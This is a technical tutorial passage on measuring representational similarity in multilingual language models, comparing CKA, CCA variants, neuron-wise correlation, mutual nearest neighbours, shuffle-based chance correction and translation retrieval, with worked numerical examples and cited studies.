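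Representations of two languages can be arranged similarly even when the languages don't share a network. In *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?*, Wu (2022) used CKA to compare parallel sentences across BERT models that had each learned a single language. No later layer in such models processes both languages, however similar their representations are. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, recall an older finding that word vectors trained separately on different languages had such similar relationships that a linear map could translate between them. Similar content in the training texts may be enough to produce this similarity, because French and English news both contain articles about elections and football.

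Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) face this limitation in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*. They gave six models, including Llama-3.1-8B and two versions of Gemma-2, descriptions of colours such as "dark green" in up to ten languages. They used CKA with an RBF kernel to compare the similarity tables of matched colours for pairs of languages. The scores ranged from about 0.15 to 0.7 and were highest in the early to intermediate layers. They conclude that the models' colour geometry is partly universal across languages. The scores are evidence that red is near orange in both English and Spanish, but the two languages' colours could still be in different places.

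The team also compared the models' tables with distances in a colour space that approximates human perception, and these scores were only 0 to 0.2. CKA suits this comparison better because it ignores shared axes, and a perceptual space with three coordinates shares none with a hidden state that has thousands.

### High-variance directions dominate

To see which features of the sentences determine the score, we can rewrite it in terms of eigenvectors. The eigenvectors $u_i$ of $K$ are independent patterns of variation across the English sentences, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ measures how much variance its pattern accounts for. Let $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ be the same for French. Then

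$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i \, \mu_j \, \langle u_i, v_j \rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}.$$

The term $\langle u_i, v_j \rangle^2$ is 1 if an English pattern and a French pattern are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The formula multiplies this term by both eigenvalues, so a pattern with ten times the variance of another in both languages counts a hundred times as much.

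Suppose each language has three patterns, with eigenvalues of 10, 1 and 1. The largest is the same in both languages, and the other two are unrelated across languages. CKA is then 100/102, or 0.98. If the large pattern is the topic of the sentence and the small ones hold everything else, the model could share only the topic across languages and still score close to the maximum of 1. This is a practical concern with FLORES+, since most of its segments have neighbours from the same article.

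The dominant pattern may reflect sentence length rather than meaning. Suppose the first token of every input has a value of 1,000 in one of a model's extreme coordinates, and the other tokens have values near zero there. Averaging over a sentence of 20 tokens gives 50, and over one of 25 tokens it gives 40. The averaged coordinate therefore depends on sentence length, and if the other coordinates vary only by about 1, it determines nearly the whole score. Long English sentences usually have long French translations, so CKA would be high. Researchers can guard against this by leaving the first token out of the average and reporting how much of $\sum_i \lambda_i^2$ comes from the largest eigenvalue.

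In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) measured how much CKA overlooks. They took BERT's representations of sentences and deleted the principal components, which are directions of variation ordered by variance, starting with the smallest. As they deleted more components, they tracked the CKA between the reduced and intact representations, and the accuracy of a simple classifier at predicting whether a sentence was positive or negative. They counted a change as noticeable if it exceeded the average difference between BERT models trained from different random starting points.

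In the last layer, CKA passed the threshold only after 97 per cent of the components were deleted. By then the classifier's accuracy had dropped from 80 to 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The same insensitivity could hide evidence about a pivot language. A literal English pivot would lose the difference between *kennen* and *wissen*. If that difference accounts for little of the variance between sentences, CKA will be nearly the same whether or not the model keeps it.

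Ding and colleagues got better results with the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of vectors to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap. It passed the threshold after they deleted about 85 per cent of the components, when accuracy was 70 per cent. Across ten BERT models with varying numbers of components deleted, the rank correlation between the distance and the loss of accuracy was 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.75 for CKA. CKA had a slightly higher correlation when the differences came from layer depth.

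Procrustes distance also ignores rotation, so it is 0 in the three-sentence example. But a researcher can also compute the distance between matching vectors without the rotation. If we scale both sets to a total length of 1, the squared distance is then 2, so all of the agreement depends on a rotation that the model may never perform.

### CCA and its variants

CKA has three older relatives, which differ mainly in how they treat variance:

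- Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds pairs of directions, one in each language, along which the sentences' values correlate most strongly, and it ignores how much variance those directions have.
- Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first discards the directions with the least variance, and then ignores differences in variance among the rest.
- Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to correlations that account for more of one representation, but ignores how variance is distributed in the other.

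CCA gives the same score after any invertible linear transformation of either set, even one that greatly stretches a direction in which the vectors barely vary. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure with this property gives every pair of representations the same score when the vectors have at least as many coordinates as there are sentences and the sentence vectors are linearly independent. With 1,012 sentences and 4,096 coordinates, plain CCA could therefore give a perfect score to almost any two languages.

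Kornblith and colleagues compared the measures on ten image-recognition networks with the same design but different random starting points. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer of another, which should be the one at the same depth. CKA identified the right layer 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 15.1 per cent for the best version of SVCCA and 11.1 per cent for PWCCA. This result did much to establish CKA, but the gap was far smaller on transformers, the type of network that language models use. All the measures did reasonably well there, and a version of CCA was among the best.

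The conflicting conclusions about mBERT were partly due to the choice of measure. The study that found its languages moving apart from the early layers on used PWCCA, while other studies found that the languages first move together. Del and Fishel (2022) point out in *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited* that replacing PWCCA with SVCCA or CKA was enough to make that study's result agree with the others.

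### One outlier in each language

A low score can be as misleading as a high one. Suppose the English vectors for 100 sentences all lie at a distance of 1 from their average, spread evenly over ten coordinates, and every French vector is identical to its English counterpart, so CKA is 1. Suppose we then add an eleventh coordinate that is $t$ for sentence 1 in English and sentence 2 in French, and zero everywhere else.

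| Size of the outliers ($t$) | CKA |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 0.0003 |

The other 98 English vectors are still identical to their translations, so each still retrieves the right sentence. CKA falls because, as $t$ grows, everything except the eleventh coordinate becomes negligible in both tables. After centring, that coordinate is proportional to 0.99 for the outlier and −0.01 for each of the other 99 sentences. The outlier is a different sentence in each language, so the English and French columns for this coordinate have a cosine of −1/99. CKA approaches the square of this cosine, 1/99² or about 0.0001.

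If the same sentence were the outlier in both languages, CKA would instead approach 1, however badly the other 99 matched. A simple check is to recompute the score without the few sentences with the longest centred vectors. In the original example, removing sentences 1 and 2 brings the score back to 1.

Adding outliers is an extreme way to change CKA, but *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2023) shows that the score is often easy to change without substantially changing how a model behaves. In contrast, Ding and colleagues found that a classifier lost much of its accuracy while CKA hardly changed.

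A model's behaviour can stay the same under such changes because it may not depend on the distances that CKA measures. If a classifier separates two groups of points with a flat boundary, its decisions depend only on which side each point is on. Moving one group further from the boundary changes many of the similarities but none of the decisions. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) tests changes that keep groups separable in this way. CKA kept falling as the changes grew, whereas a newer measure based on latent functional maps dropped at first and then stayed at about 0.78.

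CKA is more stable when a change is small and affects all sentences alike. *POUR* (2025), a paper about removing information from trained models, proves that stretching the coordinates slightly unevenly changes the score only by an amount proportional to the unevenness. The proof does not cover a large change to a single sentence.

### What a given score guarantees

A CKA score of 0.6 or 0.9 has no obvious meaning. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) contrasts CKA on this point with model stitching, in which researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and measure how well the combined network performs. Raw CKA scores also tend to rise with wider vectors and smaller samples, so they need a null baseline.

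Gideoni and colleagues, who study whether models represent images and text alike, give the score a more exact interpretation. Let $\hat K$ and $\hat L$ be the two similarity tables, each divided by its own overall size. Then

$$\lVert \hat K - \hat L \rVert_F^2 = 2\,(1 - \text{CKA}).$$

A CKA of 0.9 therefore means that the tables are $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 0.45, apart. This is almost a third of the greatest possible distance, 1.41, which corresponds to a CKA of 0. Even at a CKA of 0.98, the tables are 0.2 apart. The equation also gives a bound, since CKA is less than $1 - \varepsilon/2$ whenever the squared distance is greater than $\varepsilon$.

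This limits the total disagreement between the tables but barely constrains individual sentences. With 1,012 sentences, the row and column of any one sentence make up only about 0.2 per cent of a table's entries. If that sentence's similarities are of ordinary size, its French version could be in entirely the wrong place without changing the score much.

Gideoni and colleagues also prove that if two sets of vectors have identical similarity tables, some linear map turns one set into the other without changing any distances. When CKA is exactly 1, such a map exists after centring and rescaling. In the three-sentence example, this map is the 90-degree rotation. A researcher could construct the map, but the model may not contain anything like it.

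If the normalised tables differ, no such map exists, but a linear map that changes distances still might. Suppose a model's representations vary equally in 100 directions, and French is an exact copy of English with one of those directions stretched enormously. CKA falls to about 0.1. Dividing one coordinate by a constant, which a later layer could do with a single small weight, would make the two sets of representations identical. A low CKA is therefore weak evidence that the model processes the two languages separately.

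Such stretching does not affect CCA, and Gideoni and colleagues derive a different upper bound for it. The less of one representation the best linear map from the other can reproduce, the lower the maximum CCA score. They describe this bound as quite loose.

### Correlating matching coordinates

CKA ignores the coordinates, but vectors from the same model can be compared coordinate by coordinate. The later layers process English and French vectors with the same weights, so coordinate 57 has the same effect on those layers in both languages. Del and Fishel use this in average neuron-wise correlation (ANC), where a "neuron" is one coordinate of the pooled vectors. They proposed ANC after CKA fell to almost zero in the upper layers of a model that still matched sentences across languages and transferred skills between them.

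If $x^k$ lists the values of coordinate $k$ for all the English sentences, and $y^k$ lists them for the French ones, then for vectors with $p$ coordinates

$$\text{ANC}(X, Y) = \frac{1}{p} \sum_{k=1}^{p} \left| \text{corr}(x^k, y^k) \right|.$$

A coordinate's correlation is 1 if its value rises and falls from sentence to sentence in the same way in both languages. Because the score is a plain average over the coordinates, a researcher can see which ones lower it.

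In the three-sentence example, the first coordinate is (1, 0, −1) in English and (0, −1, 1) in French, which gives a correlation of −0.5. The second coordinate has a correlation of 0.5. ANC is therefore 0.5, whereas CKA was 1. In the outlier example, ten of the eleven coordinates still correlate perfectly, so ANC never drops below 0.91, while CKA falls almost to zero.

Taking absolute values is harder to justify. Del and Fishel argue that the next layer can reverse a negative correlation with a negative weight. But part of their case for ANC is that a classifier trained on English can be reused for French, and such a classifier has only one weight per coordinate. If a coordinate has the opposite sign in French, the classifier will use it in the wrong direction. With signed correlations, the rotated example would score 0, which better reflects what a later layer could do with it.

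Like CKA, ANC ignores a constant offset between languages, since correlations do not depend on averages. But ANC gives every coordinate equal weight, so it depends on the choice of axes. Suppose that the first coordinate holds a shared feature with a variance of 9, and the second holds an unrelated feature in each language with a variance of 1. ANC is then 0.5. If we rotate both languages together by 45 degrees, each new coordinate mixes the two features and has a correlation of 0.9, so ANC rises to 0.9. The rotation does not change the relationship between the languages, and CKA is 0.99 in both cases.

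Del and Fishel applied ANC to mBERT and to the XLM-R and XGLM model families, with up to 10.7 billion parameters, comparing English with languages such as French, German, Russian and Estonian. In all the models, similarity rose from the first layers towards the middle and declined near the output. XGLM predicts the next token, as Llama does, so the pattern is not limited to models like mBERT that fill in missing words. In mBERT and the smallest XLM-R, ANC reached about 0.7 in the most language-neutral layers.

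### Comparing the states of feed-forward neurons

The axes are less arbitrary inside the feed-forward step of each layer. This step computes an intermediate value for each of its neurons and applies a function to each value separately. Rotating the vector of these values would change what the network computes, so an individual neuron is a natural unit of comparison.

*From Neurons to Semantics* (2025), by Huang, Ye and colleagues, uses these neurons in a method called NeuronXA. In its main version, a neuron's state for each token is 1 if its activation is above zero and 0 otherwise. Another version uses the size of the activation. The researchers pool the states of a sentence's $T$ tokens with weights that increase with position,

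$$w_t = \frac{t}{1 + 2 + \dots + T},$$

because later tokens have had access to more of the sentence. In a sentence of 21 tokens, the last gets about 9 per cent of the weight and the first 0.4 per cent.

Let $c_{ij}$ be the cosine between sentence $i$ in one language and sentence $j$ in the other. The score at a given layer is the share of sentences that are mutual closest matches with their translations, meaning that $c_{ii}$ is higher than both $c_{ij}$ and $c_{ji}$ for every $j \neq i$. The final score for a pair of languages is the average over layers. The rotated copy that got a perfect CKA would score 0 on this measure.

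Huang and colleagues tested whether the score predicts how well a model performs in each language. They used 100 parallel sentences per language pair and nine models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The score had an average correlation of 0.96 with results on three multilingual benchmarks and 0.85 with results on two tests of transfer between languages. With the same weighting of tokens, MEXA, a similar method that uses ordinary hidden states, averaged 0.90 and 0.79.

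Much of that advantage comes from certain models. On a reading-comprehension benchmark, the neuron-based score had a correlation of 0.94 for Qwen-2.5-14B, while MEXA had 0.61. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two were almost equal, at 0.96 and 0.95. The advantage also varied with the test sentences. When the researchers used Llama-3.1-8B to find translations in both directions, neuron states raised accuracy for well-resourced languages from 17 to 58 per cent on Tatoeba, a collection of short sentences, but only from 84 to 87 per cent on FLORES-200, an earlier version of FLORES+.

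The correlations do not show that shared representations cause the better performance. A language with more training text is likely to have both better benchmark results and closer matches with English, even if neither causes the other. Comparing languages with similar amounts of training text would be a stronger test. Relatedness between languages also matters. In Llama-3.1-8B, Italian and French scored 0.84, while English and German scored 0.73. Italian and French have many similar words, so some of the same neurons may respond to spelling as well as to meaning.

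## Comparing nearest neighbours and correcting scores for chance

CKA depends on every similarity in the table, including how far a sentence about football lies from one about volcanoes. Mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN) depends only on the closest sentences. For each sentence, a researcher lists the $k$ nearest other sentences in the same language, once in English and once in French, and counts how many are on both lists. If $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$ are the two lists for sentence $i$, then

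$$\text{mKNN}(X, Y) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_X(i) \cap N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

Suppose that hidden states have a single coordinate, and that we compare five sentences with $k = 2$.

| Subject | English position | French position | Nearest two in English | Nearest two in French | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| election | 0 | 0 | parliament, football | parliament, football | 2 |
| parliament | 1 | 1 | election, football | election, football | 2 |
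| football | 4 | 40 | tennis, parliament | rain, tennis | 1 |
| tennis | 6 | 60 | football, parliament | rain, football | 1 |
| rain | 13 | 45 | tennis, football | football, tennis | 2 |

The lists share eight of ten entries, so mKNN is 0.8. The distance from parliament to football is 3 in English and 39 in French, but this does not lower the score, because football is the second-closest sentence to parliament in both. The order within a list does not matter either, as the last row shows.

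Because mKNN ignores distances, outliers barely affect it. In the earlier example with one outlier in each language, CKA fell to 0.0003. With $k = 10$, mKNN stays at 0.9 or above however far the outliers move, because each outlier can change only one entry in any neighbour list. Like CKA, though, mKNN gives a rotated copy a perfect score.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The measure became popular through *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), in which Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued that neural networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where people see only the shadows of real things. On this view, pictures and sentences are both shadows of the same world, so models that learn from either should develop similar representations as they improve.

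To test this, they took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. They ran the images through a vision model and the captions through a language model, then used mKNN with $k = 10$ to compare each image's nearest images with its caption's nearest captions. They did this for every pair of layers and reported the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbour lists agreed with those of the vision models. Huh and colleagues also cite an earlier result closer to the common-code hypothesis, in which an encoder trained on English worked with a decoder trained on French.

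They had tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. They argue that CKA is too strict, because the precise similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. When they restricted CKA to fewer and fewer neighbours, the trend became clearer. The argument is reasonable, but the trend is less convincing because they chose the measure partly for showing it. They also averaged the hidden states of each caption's tokens, because the last token's state gave no strong signal.

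The highest scores were only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this meant poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

### Scores when nothing is shared

Part of the answer depends on the null baseline, the score that remains after we shuffle one set to break the pairing. This is easy to calculate for mKNN. With 1,012 sentences and $k = 10$, each list holds 10 of the 1,011 other sentences. If the French list is random, each sentence on the English list has a 10 in 1,011 chance of also being on the French one. The expected score is therefore $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01, whatever the number of coordinates. A score of 0.16 is about sixteen times that.

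The baseline for CKA can be far higher. Suppose that every coordinate of every English and French vector is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The data are then isotropic, meaning that they vary equally in all directions, and the languages share nothing. With $n$ sentences and $d$ coordinates, each entry of $Y^\top X$ is a sum of $n$ random products, and its square averages $n$. There are $d^2$ entries, so the numerator of CKA is about $nd^2$. The matrices in the denominator, $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top Y$, contain the same kind of random entries, but each also has $d$ diagonal entries of about $n$, whose squares add $n^2d$. Hence

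$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd^2 + n^2d} = \frac{d}{n+d}.$$

The smallest Llama-2 has 4,096 coordinates, so its baseline on the 1,012 test segments of FLORES+ is 4,096/5,108, or 0.80. For the largest Llama-2, with 8,192 coordinates, the baseline is 0.89. Lowering the smaller model's baseline to 0.1 would take about 37,000 sentences.

Unrelated vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so both similarity tables have large numbers on the diagonal, where each sentence is compared with itself, and small numbers elsewhere. This makes the tables look alike whatever the sentences mean.

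Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers their effective dimension and therefore the baseline. If the French and English states each varied equally in 100 directions and hardly at all in the rest, the baseline would be 0.09. The right baseline can't be worked out from a model's specification, which is a reason to measure it.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) call this effect the width confounder in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They prove that it persists when two representations are related, with CKA approaching 1 as the vectors get wider for a fixed number of items, however weak the true relationship. In their isotropic construction, the arithmetic above gives a raw score of about $(d + cn)/(n + d)$, where $c$ is the true CKA. With $d = 4{,}096$ coordinates and $n = 1{,}012$ sentences, raising the true CKA from 0 to 0.25 raises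 the raw score only from 0.80 to 0.85.

### Choosing the best layers

Reporting the best pair of layers adds a second distortion. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, and two with 80 layers have 6,400. The highest of many chance scores lies above their average, and the gap grows with the number of scores. If $M$ is the number of pairs, $\mu$ the average chance score and $\sigma$ a measure of its spread, Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum is at most

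$$\mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M},$$

where $C$ is a constant. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so in practice the search behaves as if there were fewer pairs.

The effect is modest for mKNN. If the sentences' overlaps were independent, chance scores for 1,012 sentences would have a standard deviation of about 0.001, and the best of 1,024 independent pairs would score about 0.013 instead of 0.010. CKA has a higher baseline. When Gröger and colleagues filled the layers of two artificial models with unrelated random numbers, the highest CKA was systematically larger for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

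Larger language models are usually wider and deeper. Raw CKA can therefore rise with model size even if the larger models share no more than the smaller ones.

### Correcting a score by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct any similarity score by comparing it with scores computed from the same vectors in the wrong pairing. For English and French, this means pairing English vectors with French vectors that are not their translations.

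1. Compute the observed score $s_{\text{obs}}$ from the correctly paired sentences.
2. Shuffle the French sentences, so that each English sentence has a random French partner, and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Put the observed and shuffled scores in order and find the threshold $\tau$ that only the top 5 per cent exceed. With 200 shuffles there are 201 scores, and $\tau$ is the 191st from the bottom.
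4. Rescale the observed score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score remains 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}} - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right).$$

If the observed CKA is 0.85 and the threshold is 0.80, the calibrated score is (0.85 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.25, which is also the true value in the isotropic example. With a threshold of 0.20, the same raw score would give a calibrated score of 0.81, so identical raw scores can represent very different amounts of agreement.

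When a study reports the score of the best pair of layers, it has to repeat the search for that pair in every shuffle. For each shuffle, the researcher applies the same new sentence order to all the French layers, recomputes the score for every pair, and adds the highest to the list of chance scores. Correcting each pair separately and then picking the best does not work, because the selection inflates the result again.

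The shuffles also give a p-value, which is the share of all scores, including the observed one, that are at least as high as the observed score. With 200 shuffles it cannot be lower than 1/201, or about 0.005. Shuffling takes little computation because it only relabels the rows and columns of a similarity table that the researcher has already computed. Gröger and colleagues report that 200 shuffles of one pair of layers took 20 milliseconds for CKA and 52 for mKNN on an old graphics card.

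### From Plato to Aristotle

They then repeated the test of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis on the same 1,024 image-caption pairs, with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which gives 204 combinations. For each measure, they correlated the score with the language model's capability, before and after the correction. The Procrustes figures come from only 48 combinations.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After correction |
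|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| CKA with an RBF kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| mKNN, $k = 10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, $k = 100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Unbiased CKA sets the diagonals of the similarity tables to zero before comparing them, which by itself removes much of the inflation. Its scores showed a weaker trend before the correction for chance and no trend after it.

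Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Comparisons using an RBF kernel narrow enough to capture only nearby items showed no agreement after correction for chance, so distances did not match even at close range.

They write that the trend in the global measures "largely disappears", which is a little strong for linear CKA because the remaining correlation of 0.45 is not negligible. All 204 combinations also stayed significantly above chance on both CKA and mKNN. The correction mostly removed the evidence that agreement grows with capability, so a claim that larger models share more across languages needs the same check if it rests on raw CKA.

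### Larger collections

Whether ten neighbours are "local" depends on how many items they are chosen from. Out of 1,024 captions, the ten nearest are the closest 1 per cent, and some may have little to do with the query. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested whether the agreement holds when the collection, which they call the gallery, is much denser. They kept the original 1,024 pairs as queries but drew the neighbours from up to a million Wikipedia images and captions, and then from 15 million web pairs.

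With $k = 10$, the agreement between DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, and OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Llama, fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With $k = 1$, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. These scores are still far above chance, because the baseline falls too, but the two models shared almost no neighbours. Koepke and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a car. In a large gallery, the vision model finds another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so the neighbours differ even though both are good matches.

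The task getting harder does not fully explain the decline, because agreement between pairs of language models and between pairs of vision models fell much less in the same galleries. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA, for instance, agreed on the single nearest neighbour about 60 per cent of the time throughout.

The trend with capability also depended on gallery size. With a million items and $k = 10$, better language models no longer agreed more with the vision model. When Koepke and colleagues raised $k$ in proportion to the gallery, to 10,000 neighbours out of a million, both the agreement and the trend returned. They interpret the original result and its Aristotelian revision as agreement about coarse categories, such as whether something is a car. This interpretation does not contradict the shuffling correction, which tests whether agreement exceeds chance, not how fine-grained it is.

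Koepke and colleagues drew a trend line through the models in the original study and found that newer language models fell off it when they measured capability with reasoning and knowledge tests. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, recovered a trend by using better captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between a test of general knowledge and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on detailed descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after they cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so the quality of the text seems to matter more than its quantity. All of these results used $k = 10$ and 1,024 items, so the objection about coarseness still applies.

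### Matching neighbours without matching distances

mKNN and CKA differ in two ways at once. mKNN is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these differences by adding a global measure that ignores distances. The measure uses a minimum spanning tree for each representation, which is the set of $n - 1$ links that connects all $n$ items with the least total length. The score is the share of links that the two trees have in common.

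After the shuffling correction, tree overlap rose with model capability much as mKNN did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 combinations. You et al. conclude that models agree on the global pattern of relationships as well as on neighbourhoods. But the tree is a weak test of global agreement. It always includes the link from each item to its single nearest neighbour, and at most two items can share such a link. At least half of the tree's links are therefore nearest-neighbour links, so tree overlap would be expected to agree with mKNN.

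Their second experiment is more informative. They kept the shared neighbours and links but gave each one a weight that falls as its two distances diverge:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X - \log D_Y|}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the distances after rescaling, and $\tau$ is a tolerance, unrelated to the threshold above. If one distance is 10 per cent longer than the other, the weight is 0.91 at a tolerance of 1 and 0.39 at a tolerance of 0.1. Weighting reduced mKNN to 85.6 per cent of its unweighted score at a tolerance of 1, 39.2 per cent at 0.1 and 5.8 per cent at 0.01. Tree overlap fell slightly further at each tolerance, to 83.0, 34.9 and 5.5 per cent of its unweighted score.

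You et al. acknowledge that any strict enough tolerance would lower the score, so they put more weight on the trend with capability, which flattened as the tolerance shrank. Keeping 85.6 per cent of the score at the mildest setting would correspond to distances about 17 per cent apart, if all the shared neighbours had the same mismatch. Neighbours that two models share may therefore be at roughly similar distances in both, but not match precisely enough to suggest a single geometry.

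### Topic, length and duplicates

A full shuffle tests whether two sets of vectors are related at all. Parallel sentences can be related for reasons that have little to do with their specific meanings. In FLORES+, for example, several segments come from the same article. Suppose that a model puts the other segments from the same article at the top of the neighbour list in both languages and fills the remaining places at random. Those segments alone take up about 2.6 of the ten places, so mKNN would be about 0.27, or 27 times the chance level. A model could get this score by recognising only the subject of each article.

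Gröger and colleagues note that grouped items call for restricted shuffles, which either reorder items within their groups or move whole groups. In parallel text, moving whole groups would mean swapping French articles that have the same number of segments. This keeps segments from one article together, so it holds constant the 0.27 in the example and tests for agreement beyond it, such as whether two articles on football are close in both languages. Shuffling segments within each article also preserves the relationships between articles, so it tests only for agreement about individual sentences.

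Suppose the mKNN is 0.40. A full shuffle might give a threshold of 0.01 and a calibrated score of 0.39. If shuffling within articles gave a threshold of 0.35, the calibrated score would be 0.08, and most of the apparent agreement would come from shared subject matter.

Shuffling within small groups leaves many pairs intact, because a random reordering keeps one item per group in its original place on average, whatever the group's size. With 281 articles, about 281 of the 1,012 pairs would still be correct after the shuffle, which raises the threshold and can hide real agreement. It is simpler to exclude segments from the same article from the neighbour lists, though segments from other articles on the same topic would remain.

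Sentence length can inflate mKNN, just as it can inflate CKA. Researchers could shuffle sentences only within groups of similar length, but the groups would have to be narrow. If the vectors reflected only length, shuffling within groups of 50 would reduce the overlap between ten-item lists to about 10/50, and researchers would wrongly attribute the lost agreement to meaning. It may be easier to list the ten other sentences closest in length to each sentence, then report how much the English and French neighbour lists overlap with that list.

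Duplicates need to be removed before any shuffle. Two copies of a sentence are each other's nearest neighbours in every language, which adds 0.1 to their overlap at $k = 10$ and makes it 1 at $k = 1$. Koepke and colleagues removed duplicates from their large galleries and still found that most of the remaining matches were near-copies, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

The opposite error occurs when only one language has several translations of each sentence. If that language is French, the nearest neighbours of a French sentence are other translations of the same sentence, which have no separate counterparts in English. Koepke and colleagues created the same imbalance with images by adding up to 12 pictures for each caption. mKNN fell from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66. The models were the same throughout, so the fall came from the structure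 of the data.

### Two languages in one model

Most of this evidence comes from comparing separate models. When both sets of vectors come from one model, they have the same width, but their effective dimension can still change from layer to layer. If it were 1,000 in the middle layers and 100 near the output, the CKA baseline for 1,012 sentences would fall from 0.50 to 0.09. Even if the languages shared nothing, the raw curve would then peak in the middle of the network, as it would if they had a common code. Each layer therefore needs its own threshold.

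A researcher normally compares English and French at the same depth, which leaves 32 layer comparisons in the smallest Llama-2 instead of 1,024. Picking the most language-neutral layer still means choosing among 32 scores, so the threshold for the best one needs to account for that choice.

English and French sentences about the same event often contain the same names, numerals and punctuation, and a model that uses the same weights for both languages turns identical tokens into identical initial vectors. Some agreement would therefore appear even if the weights were random. Correcting against shuffled sentence pairs would not remove it, because shuffling also separates the matching names. Running the same sentences through an untrained copy of the model gives a second baseline. Herbst and colleagues included randomly initialised models among their reference points for images and text.

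The choice of distance also matters more. A large component that is the same in all French states has no effect on the straight-line distances between them, but it can change which states are closest by cosine. For example, among the states (1, 0), (3, 0) and (1, 1), the second is nearest to the first by cosine, but the third is nearest if 10 is added to the second coordinate of each state. Subtracting each language's average first, as CKA does, prevents a constant language component from changing the neighbour lists.

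Scores from images and captions are a poor guide to what counts as a high score between languages, because a caption omits most of a picture while a translation keeps nearly all of a sentence's meaning. The agreement between two language models given the same English text is a more relevant comparison, and Herbst and colleagues put it at around 0.5 for many pairs of early and middle layers. An even closer comparison would be the agreement between two independent French translations of the same sentences in one model, since we should not expect English and French to agree more than two French versions do.

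With ten neighbours out of 1,012, a high score would also show only coarse agreement. It would not show whether a model keeps the difference between *kennen* and *wissen*, which a literal English pivot would lose. Testing that would require a collection with many sentences that differ in little besides the verb, so that the nearest neighbours depend on it.

If translations had identical hidden states, mKNN would be 1, so a low score is evidence against the strongest form of a common code. A high score does not establish that form, because the two languages could occupy separate regions with the same layout and still score high.

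## Testing whether a sentence retrieves its translation

Translation retrieval compares English vectors directly with French ones, so unlike CKA and mKNN, it works only if the vectors for both languages are in the same coordinates. Retrieval failed on every sentence for the rotated French vectors that had a perfect CKA score in the earlier example.

The test starts with $n$ parallel sentences. At a given layer, the researcher pools each sentence's hidden states into one vector and scales it to length 1. If $s_i$ is the vector for English sentence $i$ and $t_j$ the vector for French sentence $j$, their dot product $M_{ij}$ is their cosine. P@1, short for "precision at 1", is the share of English sentences whose closest French vector is their own translation:

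$$\text{P@1}(S \to T) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[M_{ii} > M_{ij} \text{ for all } j \neq i\big].$$

The researcher then swaps the languages and repeats the search, since the two directions can give quite different results. Suppose three sentence pairs have these cosines:

| | French 1 | French 2 | French 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| English 2 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
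| English 3 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

All three English sentences retrieve French 2, so P@1 from English to French is 1/3. In the other direction, every French sentence retrieves the right English one, so P@1 is 1. *MEXA* (Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues, 2024) and NeuronXA use a stricter version that counts a pair only if each sentence is the other's closest match. Only the second pair passes, so the two-way score is 1/3.

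Random cosines would give low scores, averaging $1/n$ for P@1 and $1/(2n-1)$ for the two-way score. With 100 sentences, Kargaran and colleagues put the probability of getting a two-way score of 0.05 or more by chance at 0.00016.

### How much two languages need to share

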